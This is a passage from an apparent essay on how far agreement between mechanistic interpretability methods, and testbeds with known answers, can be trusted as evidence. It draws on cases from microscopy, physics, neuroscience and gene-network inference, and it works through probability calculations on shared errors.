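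|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64 | 36 | 0.64 |
| Second copies first half the time | 72 | 108 | 0.40 |
| Always err together | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| Same false alarms, different misses | 60 | 180 | 0.25 |

Copying half the time removes nearly three quarters of the gain from a second flag. In the last row, agreement is worse evidence than a single flag, because requiring both flags discards 40 true components that only one method flagged but doesn't discard any false ones. This could happen if two methods detect different kinds of component but respond to the same artefact.

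Stegenga and Menon point out in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that methods can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent, and that the combined evidence from such methods can support a hypothesis less than a single line of evidence does. Showing that two interpretability methods work differently is therefore not enough to establish that they are independent.

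### How independent are interpretability methods?

Some popular methods also work in similar ways. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen circuit discovery methods. Three of the main ones are edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and a newer variant, EAP-GP. All three multiply the change in a component's output between the clean and corrupted inputs by a gradient, and they differ only in where they measure the gradient. EAP-IG averages it along a straight line, while EAP-GP averages it along a path that depends on the model.

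If a component's output is the same on both inputs, the change is zero, so all three methods score its edges at zero whatever the gradient is. ACDC has the same problem when its replacements come from the corrupted input, which is probably why it missed edges carrying token positions in the compiled networks. All four methods would then rate such an edge as unimportant, even though the network might depend on it.

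The three gradient methods don't share every error. In the earlier example where either of two signals was enough to produce the output, EAP missed both edges and EAP-IG found them. Agreement between EAP and EAP-IG is therefore some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than the 0.64 in the calculation suggests.

Circuit methods also share standards of success. ACDC and subnetwork probing both look for small circuits that preserve the network's output, and researchers usually judge the results by faithfulness, which can favour the worse of two circuits. If two methods find circuits with high faithfulness scores, those scores could be misleading in the same way.

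All standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs assume that a feature is a direction, so several designs might find the same seven separate directions for the days of the week even if the network represents them as a circle. Different designs can also share more specific errors. In the earlier example where feature b occurs only with feature a, both an L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active latents favour the same wrong dictionary.

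Agreement between repeated runs of one method is even weaker evidence. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG with three random seeds on two tasks in each of six language models. They measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. The circuits therefore depended little on the random choice of prompts, but every run shared the method's biases.

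Different methods also often use the same prompts, which is like examining one specimen under two microscopes. Hacking's argument lets us rule out artefacts of the microscopes, but an artefact of preparing the specimen could appear under both. Biologists once believed that cells contain structures called mesosomes, but now think that preparing the cells for microscopy creates them. A review of Robert Hudson's book *Seeing Things* (2014) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites this case as evidence that reasoning from agreement is useful but fallible. A badly chosen set of corrupted prompts could similarly mislead several circuit methods.

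### How much do the methods agree?

Researchers call conflicts between feature attribution methods the disagreement problem, a name Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2022. They found that popular methods often pick out different features as the most important for the same prediction. One simple measure of agreement is the share of two methods' top k features that they have in common. This share should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two methods each choose five words at random from a 20-word text, they will have a quarter of their choices in common on average.

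Seth and colleagues compared six circuit discovery methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They tested the three EAP variants, ACDC, and two methods that need no corrupted prompts, IBCircuit and CD-T. IBCircuit learns a mask that preserves performance while limiting the information that gets through. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both parts through the network.

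They measured faithfulness by

F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt),

where y is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names. The full model's y is y_clean on clean prompts and y_corrupt on corrupted ones. If these are 4 and −2, a circuit with y = 2.5 gets 4.5/6 = 0.75. They scored each circuit twice, once with corrupted activations outside the circuit and once with zeros. They also made a list of 15 attention heads from the published circuit and checked how many of them were among each method's top 15 components.

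| Method | F with corrupted activations | F with zeros | Listed heads in top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

With corrupted activations, the EAP variants agree almost perfectly with each other and find similar numbers of listed heads, as we might expect from their shared formula. With zeros instead, EAP-GP falls from joint first to fifth, and CD-T rises to first. A majority vote among the six methods would also be unbalanced, because three of them are EAP variants.

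ACDC included two of the listed heads, close to the average of 1.4 for 15 components chosen at random from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor results not to its search but to their own protocol, which converts its set of edges into a fixed number of components.

CD-T's circuit is faithful by both measures, but none of its top 15 components is on the list. Twelve of the 15 are MLP layers, and GPT-2 small has only twelve, so CD-T ranked every MLP layer above all but a few heads. This could reflect a general bias towards MLP layers. The faithfulness scores are for circuits with more than 15 components, so CD-T's full circuit may include some listed heads that it ranked lower. One run on one task isn't enough to settle which method is right, but the table shows that faithful circuits can have very different top-ranked components.

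### Is a published circuit an answer key?

The published circuit can't settle which method is right, because it is itself a reconstruction. *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) calls it a "ground-truth circuit" and scores methods by how many of its components they recover, but a high score means only that a method agrees with the researchers who inferred the circuit.

Agreement between two investigations is useful evidence if they are unlikely to make the same errors. But the original study and many automated methods both replace activations using paired prompts, and both often measure the difference between the model's scores for two names. If these choices hide part of the mechanism, both investigations may miss it, and the automated method will get a higher score for missing the same part.

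A method can also lose points for finding a component that the earlier researchers left out. For example, they did not examine the first MLP layer, which strongly affects the model's answer. Seth and colleagues' reference list contains only attention heads, so an MLP layer can never count as correct. A method that ranked the first MLP layer among its top 15 components would have one fewer place for a listed head.

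The published circuit could be mostly right and still be a poor reference for small differences between methods. For example, EAP-GP found ten of the listed heads and EAP-IG found nine, but one questionable head on the list could easily explain that difference.

### Hudson's objection

Hudson argues in *Seeing Things* that agreement between methods is much less valuable than philosophers think. He says the idea of independence "lacks clarity". He also thinks scientists should rely on the most reliable method available, and that adding less reliable ones is then unnecessary.

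The first complaint partly concerns the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition of independence. Sober treats two witnesses as independent if, once we know the truth, one witness's report doesn't help predict the other's. Hudson objects that a witness's report would then be independent of itself, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that this is a mistake. In the earlier example, a method flags a true component with probability 0.8. If we already know that it flagged the component, that probability becomes 1. The report is therefore not independent of itself, and counting it twice adds nothing.

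The definition is clear enough, but it's harder to find out whether two methods satisfy it. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that mathematical models can't feasibly have the kind of independence that one defence of Levins's reasoning needs. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts that criticism but replies that agreement can raise confidence a little without full independence, while high confidence requires more. The table of flags supports a qualified version of this reply. Agreement between methods with partly shared errors still raised the probability from 0.31 to 0.40, but agreement between methods with the same false alarms and different misses lowered it.

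A better reply to Hudson's second complaint is that a less reliable method can still provide evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 components are true, and the best method flags 90% of the true components and 10% of the false ones. It then flags 90 true and 90 false components, so each flagged component has a 0.5 probability of being true. A weaker, independent method flags 70% of true components and 30% of false ones. If it also flags a component, the probability rises to 63/90 = 0.7, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 27/90 = 0.3. Without the weaker method, we would assign 0.5 to both groups.

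The reviewer makes the same point with a medical example. Suppose one small randomised trial indicates that a drug slightly reduces deaths, and ten large studies of a less reliable kind indicate that it increases them. Doctors would be foolish to consider only the trial.

Hudson's advice is right in the more limited case where a method flags true and false components equally often. Such a method gives no information, so its agreement should count for nothing. For example, the SAE scores that Zhong and colleagues tested on their decision-tree models distinguished relevant fields from irrelevant ones no better than chance. But without a known answer, we might not realise that a method is this poor, and its agreement with a good method would look like confirmation.

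Hudson also recommends what he calls targeted testing, in which scientists look for independent evidence that bears on a specific doubt about a method. This fits well with the approach of Schupbach, who argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that standard probabilistic definitions of diversity are unsatisfactory and offers an explanatory account instead. For interpretability, we could list the ways in which several methods might agree and still be wrong, then choose a further test that doesn't have the same weakness:

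| Possible reason for a false agreement | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|
| The gradient is a poor guide to a large change | Replace the activation and run the network |
| The paired prompts don't vary something the mechanism needs | Use different pairs, or a method that needs only clean prompts |
| Replacing the signals outside the circuit distorts the result | Use a different kind of replacement |
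| The feature isn't a single direction | Check whether several latents together describe it better |

If an agreement survives these tests, fewer explanations remain besides the methods being right. Agreement from one more variant of EAP would leave most of the alternative explanations possible.

### What disagreement shows

When two methods answer the same question and only one flags a component, at least one of them is wrong. In the first example, where the methods are independent and equally accurate, the first method flags 80 true components, and the second misses 16 of them. The first also flags 180 false components, and the second correctly leaves out 144 of those. The probability that a component flagged only by the first method is a true one is therefore 16/160 = 0.1, the same as before either method was applied, because the two results cancel out.

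But the methods may be measuring different things. A faithfulness test shows whether a circuit is enough for the task, while removing the circuit shows whether the network needs it. If the network has spare components that can take over when the circuit is removed, the circuit can be enough for the task without being needed.

This may partly explain why two studies of indirect object identification in GPT-2 got contrasting results. Seth and colleagues kept the circuit found by EAP-IG, replaced activations in the rest of the model with corrupted ones, and found that the behaviour was fully preserved. Zheng and colleagues removed the chosen components instead. Accuracy fell by only 0.17% when they removed those chosen by attribution patching with integrated gradients, a method similar to EAP-IG, but by about 71% when they removed a nearly equal number chosen by direct activation patching. The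 comparison is only suggestive, because Zheng and colleagues treated each MLP neuron as a component, while Seth and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one.

Two methods can also describe the same component differently because they measure different things. In a circuit for predicting acronyms, earlier researchers had found two attention heads that could either pass letter information on or use it to choose the answer, depending on the intervention. S3martCirc gave each head only one of these roles. Zheng and colleagues explain that S3martCirc measures a head's main contribution across many prompts, whereas the earlier researchers tested what it could do under isolated interventions. Both descriptions could be correct, but Zheng and colleagues could give the same explanation if S3martCirc had misclassified the heads.

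Wimsatt's procedure includes explaining any disagreement, and the study of group selection shows why that can be worth the effort. The twelve models seemed to confirm one another until the beetle experiments contradicted them, which led biologists to look for assumptions the models shared. An interpretability method that disagrees with the rest could likewise expose a shared error, especially if it doesn't rely on the same prompts, gradients or score, so a researcher who discards it as an outlier may lose the only means of finding that error.

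## What do known answers add to agreement, and can either replace the other?

Hacking also argues from a known answer that microscopes can be trusted. His example is the labelled metal grids that Skaer used to find the same platelets under two microscopes. To make one, manufacturers draw a large grid in pen and ink with a letter in each square, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished grid is barely visible to the naked eye, but a microscope shows the same squares and letters as the drawing. Hacking is sure that the microscope's image is accurate because "we made the grid to be just that way".

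A sceptic could ask how we know that the shrinking worked. Hacking replies that we can check the grid with a dozen kinds of microscope that rely on unrelated physical processes. The known answer therefore rests partly on agreement between microscopes, but only the drawing lets us predict what they should show before anyone looks. If the shrinking had failed, all the microscopes would have to be wrong in a way that reproduced the drawing.

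A compiled network is like the grid, because its makers know how they produced every part. The comparison is weaker for networks trained to implement a chosen circuit. Gupta and colleagues checked theirs mainly by swapping activations, which is also how ACDC tests an edge. The known answer and the method can therefore both be wrong about a component whose contribution is constant.

The grid also doesn't show that a microscope shows cells accurately. Its metal lines are sharp and sturdy, while cell tissue is mostly transparent and easily damaged by staining. To decide whether the dots in the platelets were real, Skaer still had to compare images from two microscopes.

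### Does the test signal resemble the real one?

Physicists often check an instrument with a surrogate signal, a known signal that stands in for the one they are looking for. Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, examines how they use such signals to show that an experiment would have detected an effect if there had been one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer that reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. The entry lists such calibration as one of several strategies for validating a result, and adds that no strategy or combination of them guarantees a correct result.

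In one of Franklin's cases, the surrogate was the same as the signal. In 1962, physicists wanted to know whether the neutrinos produced along with muons (heavier relatives of electrons) were the same as those produced along with electrons. If so, their detector should have recorded about 29 showers of sparks from electrons, but it recorded only six candidates. To find out what an electron shower looked like, the physicists fired electrons of the expected energy into two of the detector's chambers. The six candidates looked quite different from the showers these electrons produced, so the physicists concluded that there were at least two kinds of neutrino.

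The surrogate was more controversial in early searches for gravitational waves. In 1969, Joseph Weber claimed that a large aluminium bar was picking up about seven pulses of gravitational radiation a day, over a thousand times the rate physicists expected from cosmic events. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but their detectors might not have been good enough.

The sociologist Collins used this dispute in his book *Changing Order* (1985) to illustrate what he calls the experimenters' regress. We need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. But to know whether a detector is good, we have to check that it gives the right result, which depends on whether there are waves. Interpretability has a similar circle. A good method identifies the right mechanism, but for an ordinary model, our methods are the only way to find out what the right mechanism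 is.

Weber's critics tried to break the circle by sending pulses of known energy into their bars. Their detectors registered the pulses, and Weber admitted that his was twenty times less efficient at detecting them. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, quotes Collins's objection that this kind of test assumes "near identity of effect" between the surrogate and the unknown signal. A pulse applied to one end of a bar might not affect it the way a wave acting on the whole bar would. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the test, but he does not argue that the critics were irrational.

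Weber instead defended his way of analysing the data. His analysis responded only to changes in the size of the bar's vibrations, while his critics' analysis also responded to changes in phase, or timing. He suggested that real waves came in longer pulses than the test signals and that his analysis was better at detecting long pulses. The critics then applied his analysis to their own data and still found no waves. One of them, Ronald Drever, also tested his detector with pulses of different shapes and lengths. The detector was less sensitive to long pulses, but he searched for them and found none.

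Franklin argues that Collins's question about the surrogate became irrelevant because the critics used both analyses. He adds that "a force is a force", which is a good reply to Weber's argument about long pulses but doesn't fully answer the worry about where the force acts. Franklin also says that nobody raised such questions at the time. According to Feiten's summary of Collins, however, one researcher did, and tried to calibrate his detector with the gravitational effect of a small rotating bar. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin calls the case atypical and says that the surrogate is clearly adequate in most experiments.

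Interpretability is closer to the search for gravitational waves than to the neutrino experiment. Nobody can build a testbed known to contain the same kind of mechanism as an ordinary language model, because nobody knows what that mechanism is. But researchers can vary the surrogate, as Drever did, and as Szablewski and colleagues did with their model organisms.

### A microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, so researchers could simulate the state of every transistor and wire while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

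Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form circuits such as adders, and adders form part of the unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording therefore knew what a satisfactory explanation would look like.

In one experiment, disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not for others. The transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, and we can't tell that a circuit adds just from knowing which games fail without it. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might mistakenly conclude that some cells specialise in Donkey Kong.

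Another analysis used an algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections. It found several types, including one that stores information between steps, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups reflect both nearby and more distant wiring. Jonas and Kording also analysed the transistors' activity. They concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

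Agreement between methods wouldn't have prevented the mistake about Donkey Kong. Suppose a second method forced each transistor on instead of off and found that the same 385 mattered for particular games. We would have better evidence that those games depend on those transistors, but the transistors still wouldn't specialise in games. Similarly, if two circuit discovery methods select the same attention head, their agreement supports the claim that the head matters for the task, but not any particular description of what the head does.

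The study doesn't provide error rates, because Jonas and Kording judged informally whether each result counted as understanding. They also acknowledge that the experiment with disabled transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running whole games. The choice of task may therefore partly explain the failure.

### Gene networks

Biologists have tested agreement between methods more directly. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Network inference methods use measurements of gene activity to work out which genes regulate which. The DREAM5 competition tested many of these methods in 2010, and Marbach and colleagues published the results in 2012.

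*TIGRESS*, a paper by one of the participating teams, reports that each team received four sets of gene activity data and a list of transcription factors, and submitted a ranked list of regulatory links for each dataset. The teams didn't know the reference networks, so they couldn't tune their methods to the answers. After the deadline, the organisers revealed that one dataset was simulated and that others came from real organisms, including the bacterium *E. coli* and yeast.

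According to *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks*, a review of such methods, no single method was best in every DREAM challenge. In an earlier round, pooled predictions did about as well as the best individual ones, even when the pool included weak methods, and later rounds confirmed that pooling works well. This is evidence against Hudson's advice to rely on the most reliable method alone. If the best method changes from one dataset to the next, someone studying a new organism can't tell which one to use, and pooling means they don't have to choose.

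*ComHub* later pooled the predictions of 35 DREAM5 methods to find hubs, the genes that regulate many others. It compared how many genes each gene was predicted to regulate with how many it regulates in the reference network. The correlation was 0.71 for the simulated network but only 0.38 for *E. coli*. Someone who had tested the pool only on simulated data would have expected much better results on *E. coli*. However, the *E. coli* reference contains only links that biologists have verified. Correctly predicting an unverified link would count against a method, so gaps in the reference may explain part of the difference.

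After the first few methods, adding more helped little. Together, six randomly chosen methods reached, on average, 90% of the full pool's correlation on the simulated network and 85% on *E. coli*. The other 29 may have made many of the same errors as those six, or the data may not have contained enough information to do better. *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks* uses the DREAM5 data to develop a measure of how much two methods differ, to help choose good combinations.

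Pooling differs from accepting only what every method reports, because a link can rank high in a pooled list even if some methods miss it. But both depend on the methods not sharing too many errors. Without the organisers' answer keys, we wouldn't know that pooling worked in these competitions.

### How often are two methods wrong together?

A testbed can show how reliable the agreement between two particular methods is. In the previous section's example, 100 of a network's 1,000 components belonged to the mechanism, and each method flagged 80% of those and 20% of the others. If the methods erred independently, a component that both methods flagged had a 0.64 probability of belonging to the mechanism.

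We can measure the overlap in their errors instead of assuming independence. Suppose a testbed contains 1,000 components that are known not to belong to the mechanism, and each method wrongly flags 200 of them. If their errors were independent, both methods would flag about 40 of the same components. Instead, they both flag 120, so the rate of shared false alarms is 12% rather than 4%. For a component with two flags in a new model, the probability of belonging is then

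(0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.12) = 0.064 / 0.172 ≈ 0.37.

One flag gives 0.31, so the second method adds very little. For a new model with 1,000 components, the full results would be:

| Flagged by | True components | False components | Probability of belonging | Probability if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 64 | 108 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| The first method only | 16 | 72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
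| Neither method | 4 | 648 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

When false alarms overlap, a second flag is weaker evidence for a component and a missing second flag is weaker evidence against it.

This calculation still assumes that the methods miss true components independently. A testbed could also measure how much their misses overlap, but the overlap matters less here. Each method finds 80 of the 100 true components, so between 60 and 80 of them must be found by both. The probability that a component flagged by both methods is a true one therefore stays between 0.36 and 0.43.

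A more important assumption is that the methods' errors overlap as much on the new model as on the testbed. The probability would fall to 0.26 if the methods shared all their false alarms on the new model, and return to 0.64 if those errors were independent. The experiments with model organisms showed that a method's results can change a great deal with how researchers trained the model, so the overlap between two methods' errors might change too.

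We can partly check whether the testbed's error rates carry over to the new model by counting the components each method flags there. If the rates do carry over, each method should flag about 260 components, with about 172 flagged by both. Very different counts would suggest that the rates have changed.

But the expected counts don't prove that the rates are right. Suppose instead that 200 of the model's 1,000 components belong to the mechanism, and that each method flags 90% of the true components and 10% of the false ones, with independent errors. Each method then flags 180 true and 80 false components, again 260 in total. Both methods flag the same 162 true and 8 false components, or 170 in total. An auditor who could see only the flags would find it almost impossible to tell this model from the earlier one. Yet a component with two flags now has a 0.95 probability (162/170) of belonging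 to the mechanism, instead of 0.37. To choose between these figures, the auditor needs error rates from known cases or some other information about how many components belong.

Interpretability researchers already have some of the data for such measurements. For example, Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit discovery methods on the same 16 networks. They compared the methods' overall scores, but the same results could also show how often two methods wrongly select the same edge. The errors would have to come from many networks, because errors within one network may share a cause.

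### Planting a known effect in real data

Researchers can add a known effect to the data they want to study instead of building a separate testbed. Statisticians call a dataset a plasmode if it comes from a real process and researchers know part of the truth about it.

Physicists used a similar approach in a dispute over a possible heavy neutrino. In 1985, John Simpson reported a small kink in the energy spectrum of electrons from radioactive decay, which suggested that some decays produced a neutrino with a mass of 17 keV. Within the year, five other experiments found no kink. According to Franklin, this agreement did not settle the matter. Simpson argued that the other groups had fitted their data over such a wide energy range that the fit could hide the kink. Experiments with magnetic spectrometers also needed an adjustable correction to the spectrum's shape, which could have hidden a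 kink.

In 1993, a group at Argonne National Laboratory tested whether its own experiment could miss the kink that a heavy neutrino would produce in an energy spectrum. They added a little carbon-14 to their source of sulphur-35, which distorted the spectrum, and analysed the data as if the source were pure. From the distortion, they estimated that carbon-14 accounted for 1.4 ± 0.1% of the decays. A separate measurement gave 1.34%. A heavy neutrino's kink would have been sharper than this distortion and therefore easier to detect. Because the experiment had passed this test, the group's failure to find a kink in the spectrum of pure sulphur-35 was good evidence that there was no such neutrino.

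Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, planted effects in language models' answers to test methods for detecting bias. They wanted to know whether models treat people with two identities differently from what the separate effects of those identities predict. A common test can flag a pair of identities even when their effects merely add up, because it checks only whether the model's answers about the pair are further from a reference group's than its answers about either identity alone. Suppose describing someone as a woman raises a model's anxiety ratings by 3 points, and describing someone as Muslim raises its depression ratings by 4. If the effects add up, the ratings for Muslim women are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group's, so the test flags them.

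To measure such false alarms, the researchers took models' real answers and removed all interactions between identities while keeping each identity's separate effect. They made 150 of these datasets, each with 738 pairs of identities. The common test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, compared with 0.09 for their own method. They then planted interactions of known size. Their method found 84% of these, and the common test found 32% after they corrected its significance threshold.

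These results help interpret a disagreement about real models. When the researchers audited 13 open language models, the common test flagged about 52 pairs per model, but their own method flagged only about nine of those. The two tests' error rates on the altered data are a good reason to doubt most of the other 43. However, the researchers designed both the benchmark and one of the methods, and used the same definition of an interaction in each: a departure from simple addition. Their method was also less reliable when the altered data used whole-number answers, as questionnaires do. It raised at least one false alarm in 20% of those datasets, though every other published method they tried did so in at least 73%.

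To test interpretability methods, researchers could plant a small known mechanism in the language model they want to study. *Tracr-Injection* comes close to this by training a language model to reproduce the internal representations of a compiled network. The planted mechanism would share the model's layers and residual stream with thousands of natural ones, so the test would include much of the interference that small testbeds lack.

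Collins's objection would still apply, because the planted mechanism might be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow fine-tuning, for example, leaves traces that even simple methods can detect. Planting a mechanism also measures misses better than false alarms. Rahul and colleagues could remove every interaction from their data, so they knew that any interaction a method then flagged was a false alarm. Nobody knows how to remove all the natural mechanisms for a task from a language model without damaging the rest of the model, so researchers can't be sure that an unexpected component is a false alarm.

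### Which check should come first?

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on well-understood artificial systems before using them on the brain. Known answers help most when methods share an error, such as ignoring signals that are the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. A compiled network that depends on such a signal exposes the error immediately. The main weakness is that the test system may not resemble the one we want to understand.

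The argument for starting with agreement is that we can test it on the model of interest rather than a surrogate, because every method examines the same unknown mechanism. This is especially useful for behaviours that nobody knows how to plant realistically. But it's easy to overlook something the methods have in common. Weber reported that two detectors about 1,000 miles apart had registered pulses at the same time, which seemed to rule out local disturbances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programming error in his shared analysis of the two detectors' data had generated false coincidences.

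Known answers and agreement are better used to check each other. Tests on networks with known answers show how often methods make the same mistakes. The more often they do, the weaker their agreement is as evidence about a new model. Agreement can also reveal an error in an answer key. If several methods with different weaknesses all select a component outside the reference circuit, the testbed's makers should check whether the network uses it.

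Drever used both known answers and agreement between experiments when he weighed the evidence against Weber in 1974. He thought every experiment had a loophole, including his own, and he knew from calibrating his detector that it was less sensitive to long pulses. Other groups used an analysis that might miss certain unusual waveforms, but his detector would have registered those. Because the loopholes differed, the experiments together closed most of them, though he still did not think the evidence was conclusive.

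Known answers are more important than agreement for judging interpretability methods. With a good testbed, a researcher can estimate how often even a single method is right, provided its error rates carry over to the models being studied. If ten methods agree but there are no known cases to test them on, the researcher can't tell from the agreement alone whether the shared answer has a 0.37 or a 0.95 probability of being right. For a claim about a particular model, however, a testbed score is only background information, and researchers need evidence from the model itself.

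Sometimes the two checks conflict, as when the method with the best testbed score disagrees with several others on a new model. In the DREAM results, the best method varied between datasets, so researchers shouldn't automatically trust the best scorer. They shouldn't automatically trust the majority either, since its methods may share an error. They could plant a known mechanism of the disputed kind in the new model and see which methods find it. If only the best scorer does, the others probably missed something in the original case too, unless the planted mechanism happens to suit that method.
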